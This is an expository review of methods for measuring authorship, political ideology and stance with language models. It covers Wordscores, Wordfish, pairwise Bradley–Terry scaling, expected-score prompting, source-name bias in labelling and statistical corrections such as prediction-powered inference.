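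*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a small GPT-2 from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, so the models had no world knowledge or memory of the authors from elsewhere. They still matched every held-out book to its author. Telling eight novelists apart using whole books is an easy test, so this result doesn't show that they outperform Delta. The paper also used masking as another control, which was more informative. The models reliably learned the patterns of six of the eight authors from content words alone, five from function words alone, and three from only parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb".

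Mosteller and Wallace avoided content words because such words depend on topic, but leaving them out can discard evidence of style. Huang, Murakami and Grieve found that content words, especially nouns, contained more information about the author than function words. Some of that information must reflect topic. But a habit of writing "crappy" instead of "poor" is a matter of style, and a test that masks content words will miss it.

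Paraphrasing, the control that Desai and colleagues used, changes the wording but keeps the content. How far it lowers accuracy depends on the task. When Zhang and Zhang paraphrased news articles, SALA's F1 score for recognising one target journalist fell only from 0.827 to 0.762. In the search with no named target, the share of articles with the right author in the top three fell from 15.6% to 3.5%. Zhang and Zhang note that paraphrases often keep the original sentence structure, so they preserve more than content.

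No control completely separates style from content. Miralles-González and colleagues cite research in which several supposedly topic-neutral features varied with topic, and another study in which it was hard to change a text's style without changing its content.

Researchers need separate tests for whether a language model is relying on memory of its training data. They can use authors who cannot appear in that data, or prompt the model to name the author before training it on the task. They can also start every candidate's model from the same base, as Huang, Murakami and Grieve's method does with GPT-2. If a disputed text was in GPT-2's training data, every copy would predict it more easily, so no candidate should gain much of an advantage.

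Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the Inner Music*, applied this last test to literary style. They trained two language models, Llama-3 8B and Google's Flan-T5 XL, to name the author of a single sentence of 20 to 50 words. The sentences came from 81 novels by 27 authors, published between 1839 and 1937. Both models were right more than half the time and beat the two baselines, which were cosine delta, a relative of Burrows's Delta, and a linear classifier that used word counts. The models did worse on novels left entirely out of this training, but were still about 6.5 times better than random guessing. So some of what they had learned carried over to an author's other work, while the rest was specific to a book.

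The two models seem to have succeeded in different ways. Before any training on the task, Llama-3 named the right author for 33% of the sentences, while Flan-T5 did so for only one sentence in the test set. Llama-3 did best on authors with long Wikipedia pages, and it was right 88% of the time on Charles Dickens. Hicke and Mimno take this as a sign that Llama-3 had memorised many of the books. It could also have recognised some authors' styles, as later models do with unpublished writing, but Hicke and Mimno consider that unlikely.

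Training halved Llama-3's accuracy on Dickens to 44% but raised its accuracy on Marie Corelli, who is now little read, from 1% to 62%. Of the 134 Dickens sentences that the trained model got right, the untrained model had also got 133 right. Llama-3's lead over word counts on famous authors may therefore come largely from memorization. Flan-T5's lead is better evidence that a model can learn style.

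Hicke and Mimno then altered the sentences from the unseen novels to find out what that style consisted of. Removing capital letters and punctuation reduced accuracy slightly. Masking names lowered Llama-3's accuracy by about nine points and Flan-T5's by four. Masking common function words reduced accuracy more, but masking the same number of randomly chosen words reduced it at least as much, so function words had no special importance. Shuffling the words was among the most damaging changes. This keeps every word count the same, yet it made Flan-T5 less accurate than the linear classifier, which suggests that Flan-T5's advantage over counting words came from word order.

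## Placing political texts on a left–right scale

Political scientists also count words to estimate where a party or politician stands. An ideology score is a number that places a text or a person on a political scale, usually from left to right. Language models can now produce these scores from a one-paragraph prompt, and their scores for politicians and party manifestos usually agree closely with those of experts. It is hard to tell how much of that agreement comes from the text itself and how much from information about the author in the model's training data.

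Researchers can't look up a senator's true position, so they compare new scores with other measurements. In expert surveys, such as the Chapel Hill Expert Survey of European parties, political scientists place each party using everything they know about it. Roll-call scores are based on votes, and the best known, DW-NOMINATE, places members of the US Congress who vote alike close together. Crowd ratings are averages of scores from ordinary readers, often people paid to take part online. These measurements can disagree. DW-NOMINATE puts Bernie Sanders closer to the centre than Elizabeth Warren because he has sometimes voted against the Democrats, but political activists name both among the most liberal senators.

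Most studies report a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. High correlations are easy to get when politicians fall into two camps. Suppose two parties of equal size have average positions six within-party standard deviations apart. A program that scored politicians only by party would still reach a correlation of √(9/10) ≈ 0.95. Correlations within each party are therefore a harder test.

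### Wordscores and Wordfish

Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003), in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, introduced the method called Wordscores. It starts from reference texts whose positions are already known, for example from an expert survey. If Fᵢᵣ is the share of reference text r made up of word i, and Aᵣ is that text's known position, then

Pᵢᵣ = Fᵢᵣ / (sum of word i's shares over all reference texts)

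Sᵢ = Σᵣ Pᵢᵣ Aᵣ

Here Pᵢᵣ is the probability that someone who sees word i is reading text r, and Sᵢ is the word's score. A new text's score is the average score of its words, counting repeats. Suppose one reference text is scored −1 (left) and another +1 (right), and "taxpayers" makes up 0.03% of the first and 0.09% of the second. The probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, so the word's score is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. Words such as "the" score close to zero and move every text's score towards the middle, so researchers spread the scores out afterwards. Laver and colleagues used the method to reproduce published estimates for British and Irish parties, then applied it to German parties.

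Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the number of times word j appears in text i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average rate λᵢⱼ:

log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ

The text effect αᵢ accounts for differences in text length, and the word effect ψⱼ for differences in how common words are. The weight βⱼ measures how strongly a word separates the two ends of the scale, and θᵢ is the text's position on it. A program finds the values that best fit the word counts. If a word has a weight of 0.5, a text at +1 will use it e^(0.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7 times as often as an otherwise similar text at −1. The fit does not determine which end is left, so the researcher has to decide. The scale may not be left–right, because θ captures whatever most divides the texts' vocabulary, which could be their subject or the decade they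 come from.

Both methods ignore word order. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, illustrate the problem with two pro-worker sentences. In one, Karl Marx compares capital to a vampire that lives by sucking labour. In the other, Britain's Liberal Democrats promise an independent review of how to set a living wage. A human reader can see at once that Marx is much further left, but a method based on word counts has trouble detecting such differences in intensity.

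### Asking for a number

The simplest way to place a text on the scale with a language model is to ask the model for a score. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) told models to score a text from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if it had no political content. They split longer documents into sentences and averaged the numeric scores, leaving out any NAs. For example, a document whose three sentences receive 20, 40 and NA scores 30.

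In the first test, GPT-4 Turbo placed 899 tweets by members of the US Congress on a left–right scale. About 20 Americans had rated each tweet without being told who wrote it. The model's scores correlated at 0.94 with the average ratings, compared with 0.78 for a classifier based on BERT and 0.66 for one based on word counts. Both classifiers had been trained on about a million congressional tweets, though only to tell the parties apart.

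That comparison may favour GPT-4 Turbo for two reasons. Its training data runs to December 2023, after the volunteers had rated the tweets, so it may have seen them. However, GPT-4, whose data ends in 2021, still reached 0.90. GPT-4 Turbo also scored only 469 of the tweets, whereas the classifiers had to score all of them. Le Mens and Gallego made a fairer comparison by asking how many people's ratings you would have to average to predict another person's rating as well as the model did. It took seven people to match GPT-4o, three to match BERT and one to match word counts.

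The researchers then used the same method on longer material. They averaged the scores for 100 tweets by each of 98 senators, and the resulting positions correlated highly with roll-call votes. They also scored 18 manifestos from the three main British parties, dating from 1987 to 2010, which political scientists had already coded sentence by sentence. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation with that coding of 0.98 on economic policy and 0.94 on social policy. On 36 European Parliament speeches in ten languages, its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with crowd ratings, but that scale ran from opposing to supporting coal subsidies rather than from left to right.

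Newer models leave little room for improvement on these tests. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the manifesto and speech tests with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, which scored 0.98, 0.95 and 0.95. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that some researchers could run on their own computers, scored 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91. The manifestos and their expert scores have been public for years, so these models may have been trained on both.

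Benoit and colleagues averaged scores across models instead of sentences, and tested far more countries, using 235 manifestos in 21 languages. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each briefly summarized in English what a manifesto said about an issue, then scored the summary on a seven-point scale. The average scores correlated highly with expert surveys on all six issues, which included the environment and decentralization. Skipping the summaries gave substantially worse results, and translating the manifestos first also tended to lower agreement with the experts.

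They also ran a test that did not use expert judgments as the standard. In theory, parties that form a coalition will agree on a policy somewhere between their separate positions, since otherwise a compromise inside that range would suit all of them better. The models' scores for 23 coalition agreements fitted this prediction better than scores from hand-coded text. Benoit and colleagues wrote in a heading of a 2026 summary that models can locate policy positions "better than experts". Agreement with expert surveys cannot show that a model is better than the experts, and the coalition test supports only the narrower claim that the models did better than one established system of hand-coding.

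Model scores can correlate well with expert scores and still be consistently too high or too low. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) used a panel of models to score manifestos from the 2024 European elections on environmental and climate policy. The panel reproduced experts' judgements of 25 parties well overall, but its scores were an average of 0.74 and 0.83 points higher on the two 0-to-5 scales. This may be because parties promise more in a manifesto than experts expect them to do. Researchers could use the panel's scores to rank the parties, but a 4 from the panel is not equivalent to a 4 from the experts.

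### Asking which of two is further right

A score of "70 out of 100" from a model may not mean what the researcher means by it, or its meaning may change from one prompt to the next. Asking the model to compare two politicians avoids this problem. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians*, gave ChatGPT the names, parties and states of two US senators and asked which was more conservative (or more liberal). They ran all 5,151 pairs among 102 senators three times.

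They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that can also rank chess players from the results of their games. Each senator i has a position λᵢ, and the probability of being ranked further right than senator j depends only on the gap between them:

P(i further right than j) = exp(λᵢ) / (exp(λᵢ) + exp(λⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(λᵢ − λⱼ)))

If A sits 1.1 units to the right of B on the scale, the odds that A is ranked to the right of B are exp(1.1), or about 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. The probability is 50% with no gap and 90% with a gap of 2.2. The gaps add up, so if B also has a 75% chance of being ranked to the right of C, A must have a 90% chance against C. A program chooses the positions that make the full set of answers most probable.

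The distances between senators on this scale depend on inconsistencies in the language model's answers. If every answer fit a single ranking, the answers would give the senators' order but not the distances between them, and the best-fitting distances would grow without limit unless the researchers added a correction. The order is therefore probably more trustworthy than the distances.

ChatGPT's scale had an overall correlation of 0.967 with DW-NOMINATE, but only 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Denney and DiGiuseppe tested the same approach on European parties, repeating an earlier study with 347,801 pairs of party names from elections between 1979 and 2019. GPT-6 Luna's correlation with expert placements averaged 0.84, compared with 0.77 for GPT-3.5 in the earlier study.

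Pairwise comparisons also work on texts. *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (2023) used them to measure how much dislike of a party each tweet expressed. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) checked models' rankings of 100 arguments against human judgements of 934 pairs. The main drawback is that comparing every pair in a set of 1,000 texts takes almost half a million questions, so researchers usually compare each text with only about 20 others.

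### Averaging over possible answers

O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, returned to direct scores but tried to make them less arbitrary. They had GPT-3.5 score all the senators in one reply, so that each score would serve as a reference point for the next. Then they shuffled the list, repeated the request, put each set of scores on a common scale and averaged them. The averages correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties.

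Another kind of average uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers before it gives one. For a scale from 1 to 9, the expected score is

score = Σₛ s P(s) / Σₛ P(s)

where P(s) is the probability of answering s. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.1, 6 a probability of 0.5 and 7 a probability of 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 on replies that are not numbers. Its most likely answer is 6, but its expected score is (0.5 + 3.0 + 2.1) / 0.9 ≈ 6.2. This separates texts that would otherwise all receive a 6, which is useful because models tend to favour a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the campaign advertisements in one dataset either a 1 or an 8.

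Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, compared this method with the others on three sets of American political texts. The scales measured fear of immigration, negativity in advertisements and grandstanding in Congress, not left–right position. When the prompt included five examples, expected scores matched human rankings at least as well as pairwise comparisons did and needed far fewer questions. A much smaller model the researchers trained on human comparisons did about as well on advertisements and better on the other two sets.

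The method is hard to use with many leading models. Anthropic does not report these probabilities, and OpenAI gives at most the five most likely tokens for GPT-6 Luna, or none if the model reasons first. The probabilities may also add little to a model's plain answer. In the comparisons of European parties, 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 1% or above 99%, so averaging over them would give almost the same result.

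The table shows the main left–right results, along with the social-policy and subsidy scales.

| Study | Model | What the model received | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Names of US senators | Roll-call votes | 0.97 |
| O'Hagan and Schein | GPT-3.5 | Names of US senators | Roll-call votes | 0.97 |
| Le Mens and Gallego | GPT-4 | Tweets by members of Congress | Crowd ratings | 0.90 |
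| Denney and DiGiuseppe | GPT-6 Luna | British manifestos, economic policy | Expert coding | 0.98 |
| Denney and DiGiuseppe | GPT-6 Luna | British manifestos, social policy | Expert coding | 0.95 |
| Denney and DiGiuseppe | GPT-6 Luna | European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies | Crowd ratings | 0.95 |
| Denney and DiGiuseppe | GPT-6 Luna | Names of European parties | Expert surveys | 0.84 |

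### Reading the text or recognising the politician

In three of these seven tests, the model had no text to read. It could score 0.97 from names alone, so it may also score well on a famous politician's speech by recognising the speaker and recalling their reputation, rather than by working out the position from the speech.

Wu and colleagues reply that ChatGPT was not just repeating published scores. It placed Joe Manchin, a Democrat who opposes abortion, to the right of the Republican Susan Collins, although DW-NOMINATE places every Democrat to the left of every Republican. It also ranked Sanders as the most liberal senator, as activists do. These placements are good evidence that ChatGPT was not copying DW-NOMINATE, but it could still have been recalling what people write about senators. O'Hagan and Schein accept that point and call language models "Zeitgeist machines", which summarise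 what the public believes about a politician. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) prompts for this perception directly, asking which of two US federal agencies "is perceived to be more liberal".

Recalling information about a person is fine for studying reputations, but a method that relies on it would fail to infer the politics of authors the model has no information about. Le Mens and Gallego argue that scoring texts instead of names solves this, because the model can then place people it has little information about. But a model can still identify a writer from their style or subject, as Claude did with Kelsey Piper. A party name or slogan in a tweet could also give away the answer, and for-or-against labels have the same problem.

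Removing such clues is difficult. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) anonymised posts by Spain's three main party leaders before giving them to a model. About half of the posts that passed its checks contain a placeholder for removed text. It kept the names of most other politicians because many posts, especially those about corruption, would have had almost no content without them.

O'Hagan and Schein's results suggest that GPT-3.5 did not usually recognise senators from their tweets. The researchers had the model score 250 tweets by each senator, then compared each senator's average with the score it had given to the senator's name. The correlation was as high as 0.94 across both parties, but at most 0.47 among Republicans. If the model had been recognising individual senators, the two sets of scores should have matched closely within each party too. Newer models are much better at naming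 authors, so the same may not be true of them.

Invented texts avoid the problem because they contain no real person for the model to recognise. O'Hagan and Schein wrote 24 versions of a scene in which a student mentions a new community garden at dinner and a parent mutters in exasperation. In one, the father complains that he goes to work every day and this is what he sees. In another, the mother objects that people used to sleep on that land and now can't, because someone wanted to grow tomatoes. GPT-4 placed the parents about where the researchers would have, although no single word was obviously left or right. But only the researchers judged the placements, and the scenes rely on stereotypes that the researchers and the model may share.

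Ideology is much harder to infer from ordinary people's writing than from politicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely beat the majority-class baseline when it guessed the ideology of YouGov panel members from single tweets. Most people do not write to announce their politics, so the correlations in the table are weak evidence of how well a model could place the writer of the Edinburgh post.

### Prompts, model versions and countries

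Small changes in the prompt's wording seem to matter less than the choice of model. Benoit and colleagues tried nine versions of their scoring prompt and found little difference in the results. On the tweets Le Mens and Gallego studied, the correlation with crowd ratings was 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 0.18 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For Mixtral 8x7B, a French open model, it was 0.71 through its maker's online service and 0.78 in a compressed version on a laptop.

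Changes to the procedure can affect results more than changes in wording. When O'Hagan and Schein had GPT-3.5 leave out tweets it judged non-ideological, the correlation between Republicans' tweet scores and name scores fell from 0.29 to zero. It rose to 0.47 when the model also had to explain its reasoning before answering. A researcher who tries several procedures and reports only the best will overstate how well the method works.

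Companies also change or withdraw their models, which can make a published result impossible to repeat. Benoit and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with three models they could download and keep. Le Mens and Gallego also favour open models when these are accurate enough. Although they found high correlations, they advise researchers to check the method on each new topic before using it there.

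That check is hardest in countries with little existing data. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) proposes instructing a panel of models to score political actors there from the models' own knowledge. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested that kind of knowledge for Japan and South Korea by giving seven models only the names of parties and asking how much each party emphasized issues such as welfare. They took the correct answers from the share of each party's manifesto devoted to the issue, so the study tested knowledge of the parties' priorities rather than their left–right positions.

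When the models had to pick which of four parties emphasized an issue most, they were right 58% of the time, compared with at most 22% from always naming the same party. But when they had to rate one party's emphasis on an issue in four categories, from "not really addressed" to "a core priority", they were right only 22% of the time, worse than the 38% from always choosing the lowest category. Some of these errors may come from the researchers' cut-offs, since a party can reasonably call an issue a core priority without giving it 10% of its manifesto. The study also had no European or American comparison group, so it cannot show that the models did worse because of the country.

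Still, the result is a reason to prefer comparisons when a model relies on what it learned in training. Political journalists often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but they rarely give each party a score. Licht and colleagues found no such advantage for comparisons when the model was given the text.

### One dimension or several

Using a single left–right score means assuming that opinions on different issues are correlated. Someone who wants higher taxes and much less immigration may score near the middle, next to someone with no strong views on either. To address this, Le Mens and Gallego scored economic and social policy separately, and Benoit and colleagues scored six issues.

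A scale's labels can also be ambiguous. When O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 to score politicians from "libertarian" to "authoritarian", its scores for the same politician sometimes clustered around two values, as if it were switching between two meanings of the scale. A short explanation of the scale often removed the second cluster. "Left" and "right" were less of a problem for American senators, because they closely match the two parties, but they may be less clear for a country with six parties.

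Separate scales for individual issues are easy to produce because the researcher only has to change the question. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparisons for gun control and abortion, for which no such scales existed. Sanders, at the far left of the general scale, fell in the middle of the Democrats on gun control. Collins and Lisa Murkowski, both Republicans who support abortion rights, fell among the Democrats on abortion. The gun-control scores also helped predict senators' votes on a 2022 gun law, beyond what general ideology could explain. ChatGPT could not have recalled those votes because its training data ended before they took place.

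## Classifying stance and correcting for labelling errors

Researchers often need a category instead of a position on a scale, for example to measure what share of tweets oppose a new law. Stance detection is the task of assigning that category. *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021) describes its usual form, in which a program receives a text and a target and answers "favor", "against" or "neither".

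Stance depends on the target. The Edinburgh post opposes the health board but favours hiring locums, and a reader can't tell from it what the writer thinks of public healthcare. Stance also differs from sentiment, which is positive or negative emotion. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which expresses positive sentiment but opposes Trump.

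Burnham defines stance as how a person would respond to a proposition, and stance detection as working out what a human reader with a given context would infer from the text. The label can therefore depend on what the reader knows. In one widely used dataset, two tweets support the broadcaster Univision, which was in a dispute with Donald Trump. Labellers marked one tweet as against Trump and the other as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew about the dispute. In Burnham's own data, human coders disagreed on 19.5% of the texts that mentioned Trump and 34.0% of those that did not.

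Researchers have to decide what background knowledge a reader may use to interpret a text, and choose a method that can use it too. Burnham suggests starting with a small model that checks whether a text implies a statement, because it takes little compute, needs no training and gives repeatable results. If the texts depend on unstated context, Burnham recommends training a classifier on at least 1,000–2,000 labelled examples or, if that isn't possible, prompting a large model.

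### What a text expresses and what its author believes

Irony is one reason the stance a text expresses can differ from the stance its author holds. Burnham cites a Trump tweet: "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!" Burnham counts it as expressing support for global warming, since that is what a reader would infer from the words. But Trump was probably joking, and the tweet may be better evidence that he did not take the problem seriously.

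Quotation causes similar problems. During the pandemic, one Twitter user shared a post about a study that found staying at home with children more stressful than going to work. The user may have been tired of lockdowns but still supported them. Authors can also leave their views unstated. Benoit and colleagues found that models' scores for party manifestos differed from experts' judgements on decentralisation, an issue on which parties avoid stating unpopular positions.

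In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared 1,129 people's tweets about Trump, masks, lockdowns and vaccines with their survey answers on the same topics. The researchers labelled the tweets themselves, so the results show the limits of careful human reading. They almost never identified people who had given neutral answers in the survey. Among people whose answers were not neutral, about 30% of those whose tweets seemed to favour masks or vaccines had given the opposite answer in the survey.

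That 30% probably overstates the problem for the public as a whole. Joseph and colleagues chose similar numbers of people with each view, although vaccine supporters outnumbered opponents three to one in the survey. Some people had also changed their minds between the survey and the tweet. But two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet, even over similar gaps in time, so changes of mind cannot explain all of the disagreement.

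### Guessing a senator's party from one tweet

A politician's party is publicly recorded, so it is easier to check than a belief. Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, tested GPT-4 on 500 tweets by US senators from the two months before the 2020 election, half by Republicans and half by Democrats. GPT-4 identified the senators' party more accurately than every individual crowd worker, the combined answer of ten workers, and two political scientists who did not specialise in US politics. The journal version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (2025), covers 11 countries and reports an accuracy of 93.4% for the United States.

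Classifying some tweets required knowledge of current events. One praised a mother "who could soon serve on the highest court in the land". GPT-4 classified it as Republican, with the explanation that it probably referred to Amy Coney Barrett, whom Trump had nominated to the Supreme Court. It also correctly classified a tweet quoting the Psalms as Republican, on the grounds that Republicans more often stress religion in public.

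The psalm shows how this task differs from stance detection. It takes no position on any policy, so the guess depends on which party's politicians tend to post such things. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the tweets in training or recognised the senators who wrote them. The study was an early sign that a model could replace paid coders on a political task, but it does not show how well models detect the stances of ordinary people.

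### How accurate recent models are

Stance detection remains harder than those party guesses. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with reasoning turned off on 3,006 English examples and 2,584 from Chinese conversations. Each model had to label each example as favour, against or neutral.

| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
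| GPT-5.6 | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 74.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on each dataset | 79.3% | 61.0% |

GPT-5.6 mistook support for opposition in only 35 of the Chinese examples, about 5% of its errors there. Nearly all its other errors on these examples involved the neutral label, so it mainly had trouble deciding whether someone had taken a side. On the English texts, even a small model trained on the dataset's own labels scored only 79.3%, which suggests that some of the labels are debatable.

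Errors also depend on how people write. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) scored tweets for sarcasm, unnamed targets, missing context and other sources of difficulty. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, correctly classified 86% of one group of easy tweets and 38% of the hardest. It answered "none" for 1% of the easy group and 75% of the hardest, often when the author did have a stance. Fifteen remedies, including web-style retrieval and debates between models, did not reliably help. Prompts that encouraged the model to look for implied meaning also led it to find stances that weren't there.

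Some errors follow stereotypes. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) found that models wrongly associated African American dialect with opposition to Trump, and simple writing with support for marijuana.

A model can score highly without applying the researcher's definitions. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions attached to the labels in three political datasets, and the models rarely followed the new ones. Swapping definitions is an extreme test, but a researcher who uses "against" in an unusual sense should check that the model uses it the same way.

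### When the named source changes the label

A model may also label the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested this with 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos. They presented each statement without a party name and then with each of four names added, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Two OpenAI models and two Llama models classified each version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

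Adding the name of the Greens raised the probability of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party raised the probability of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. Human coders in an earlier experiment had also reacted to these two names, but not to those of the two centrist parties. The models' labels shifted with all four names, and telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

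Using the party's name to classify a statement is sometimes appropriate. A promise to "take care of the situation with the immigrants" could mean quite different things from different parties, so a coder who is allowed to use context should consider the source. But if the researcher wants to know what the words alone express, using the name is a mistake. It is especially damaging in a comparison of parties, because the model's associations with each party then become part of the evidence that the parties differ.

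Researchers can run the same check on their own data. They take a random sample of texts, make one copy with each source's name and one with no name, and submit every copy in a separate session. The copies differ only in the name, so any consistent difference between their labels must come from it. Comparing several names is important. On less divisive topics, Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference between parties, but GPT-3.5 gave more negative labels when any party was named. A researcher who tested only one party could have mistaken this for bias against that party.

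Names of individuals can have a similar effect. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, put the names of 995 public figures and matched unknown names into identical short texts. When the text gave no clue to the person's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the public figure's real occupation 17% of the time, despite instructions to use only the text. From a sentence about Sheryl Crow's walks and vegetable garden, it concluded that she worked in entertainment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in an occupation this way, and none of the three models answered from memory when the text contradicted it.

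Checking the labels against public records would not reveal the problem, because 98.6% of Luna's unsupported labels were true of the famous person. Replacing names with a placeholder eliminated the unsupported labels. The experiment did not test stance, but a model could fill in a well-known politician's position in the same way.

### How labelling errors change conclusions

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 labels 40% of 10,000 texts "against" a policy. It catches 90% of the texts that really are against and wrongly flags 20% of the others, so if p is the true share, then

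0.40 = 0.90p + 0.20(1 − p)

p = (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 0.29

The model classifies 83% of the texts correctly but overestimates the share expressing opposition by 11 percentage points, because its false positives outnumber its false negatives.

If a model's error rates are the same for two groups, its labels will understate any real difference between them. With the 0.70 in the formula, a true gap of 10 percentage points will appear as 7, which a researcher may dismiss as chance. If the error rates differ, the labels can show a gap where none exists. For example, if 29% of each party's texts are against the policy, but one party's name raises the model's specificity from 0.80 to 0.90, the model will label 33% of that party's texts as against the policy and 40% of the other's.

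Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They used 18 models to relabel texts from 37 tasks in published social science, including stance and ideology, and then tested 2,361 hypotheses. A typical one was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusion as the human labels about the statistical significance and direction of any difference.

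Conclusions drawn from the models' labels were wrong about 31% of the time for the best models and 50% for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Wrong conclusions occurred even on tasks where the models' labels were very accurate.

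The researchers call this "LLM hacking" because someone could also do it on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result.

The 31% may not apply to a typical new study. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and about half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword. Errors were also most common when the human result was close to the threshold for significance, and in those cases a different sample of human labels might have changed the conclusion too. But the study is good evidence that reporting a model's accuracy is not enough.

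### Correcting the estimate with a hand-coded sample

The formula that turned 40% into 29% needs the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers can estimate by hand-coding a random sample of texts. A small sample leaves the corrected share very uncertain. If the specificity of 0.80 came from 100 texts, its 95% margin of error would be about 0.08 either way, and the corrected share could be from 20% to 36%.

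The formula also assumes that the error rates in the sample are the same as in the texts being corrected. If the model makes different errors in different groups, correcting with overall error rates will not fix a comparison between them. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that errors in labels for online conversations varied with the structure of the conversations, and that correcting for measured error rates did not fix the results.

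Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that makes no assumptions about the model's errors. It uses the hand-coded sample to estimate how far off the model is on average. With "against" counted as 1 and anything else as 0, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate as

λ × (model's average on the other texts) + average of (human label − λ × model label) in the sample

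The number λ sets how much weight the model's labels get. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the model's bias cancels out on average, because the estimate adds it once and subtracts it once.

Suppose that humans label 500 of the 10,000 texts and mark 30% of them "against", while the model marks 42% of those 500 and 40% of the rest "against". With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.40 + (0.30 − 0.42) = 0.28. The estimate is a little lower than the humans' 30% because the model's higher share in the sample suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many opposed texts.

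Adding the model's labels improves precision by a limited amount. With the error rates in this example, the 500 human labels alone give a margin of error of about 4.0 points. The model's labels reduce it to 3.6 points with λ = 1 and 3.1 with the best λ, about 0.57. Reaching 3.1 points with human labels alone would take about 830 hand-coded texts, so 9,500 labels from the model improve precision as much as about 330 more from humans.

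Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), builds a corrected value for each text:

corrected value = model label + (human label − model label) / (probability of being hand-coded)

Texts that nobody hand-coded keep the model's label. If humans code 5% of the texts at random, each error they find counts as 20 errors. A text that the model wrongly labelled "against" gets a corrected value of 1 − 1/0.05 = −19, and an "against" text that it missed gets 0 + 1/0.05 = 20. In the example, a typical sample of 500 would contain about 71 false alarms and 14 misses. The corrected total is 4,000 − (71 × 20) + (14 × 20) = 2,860, or about 29% of the texts.

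A corrected value of −19 means nothing for a single text, but researchers can use the corrected values in a regression, for example to test whether opposition differs between parties. The method gave low bias and approximately correct margins of error across 18 tasks. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 human labels, the method's confidence intervals contained the right answer more than 86% of the time on every task, short of the usual 95%.

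The hand-coded texts don't have to be a simple random sample, but the researcher must know each text's chance of selection. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a method that uses the model's stated confidence to choose which texts to hand-code, then accounts for that choice in the estimate.

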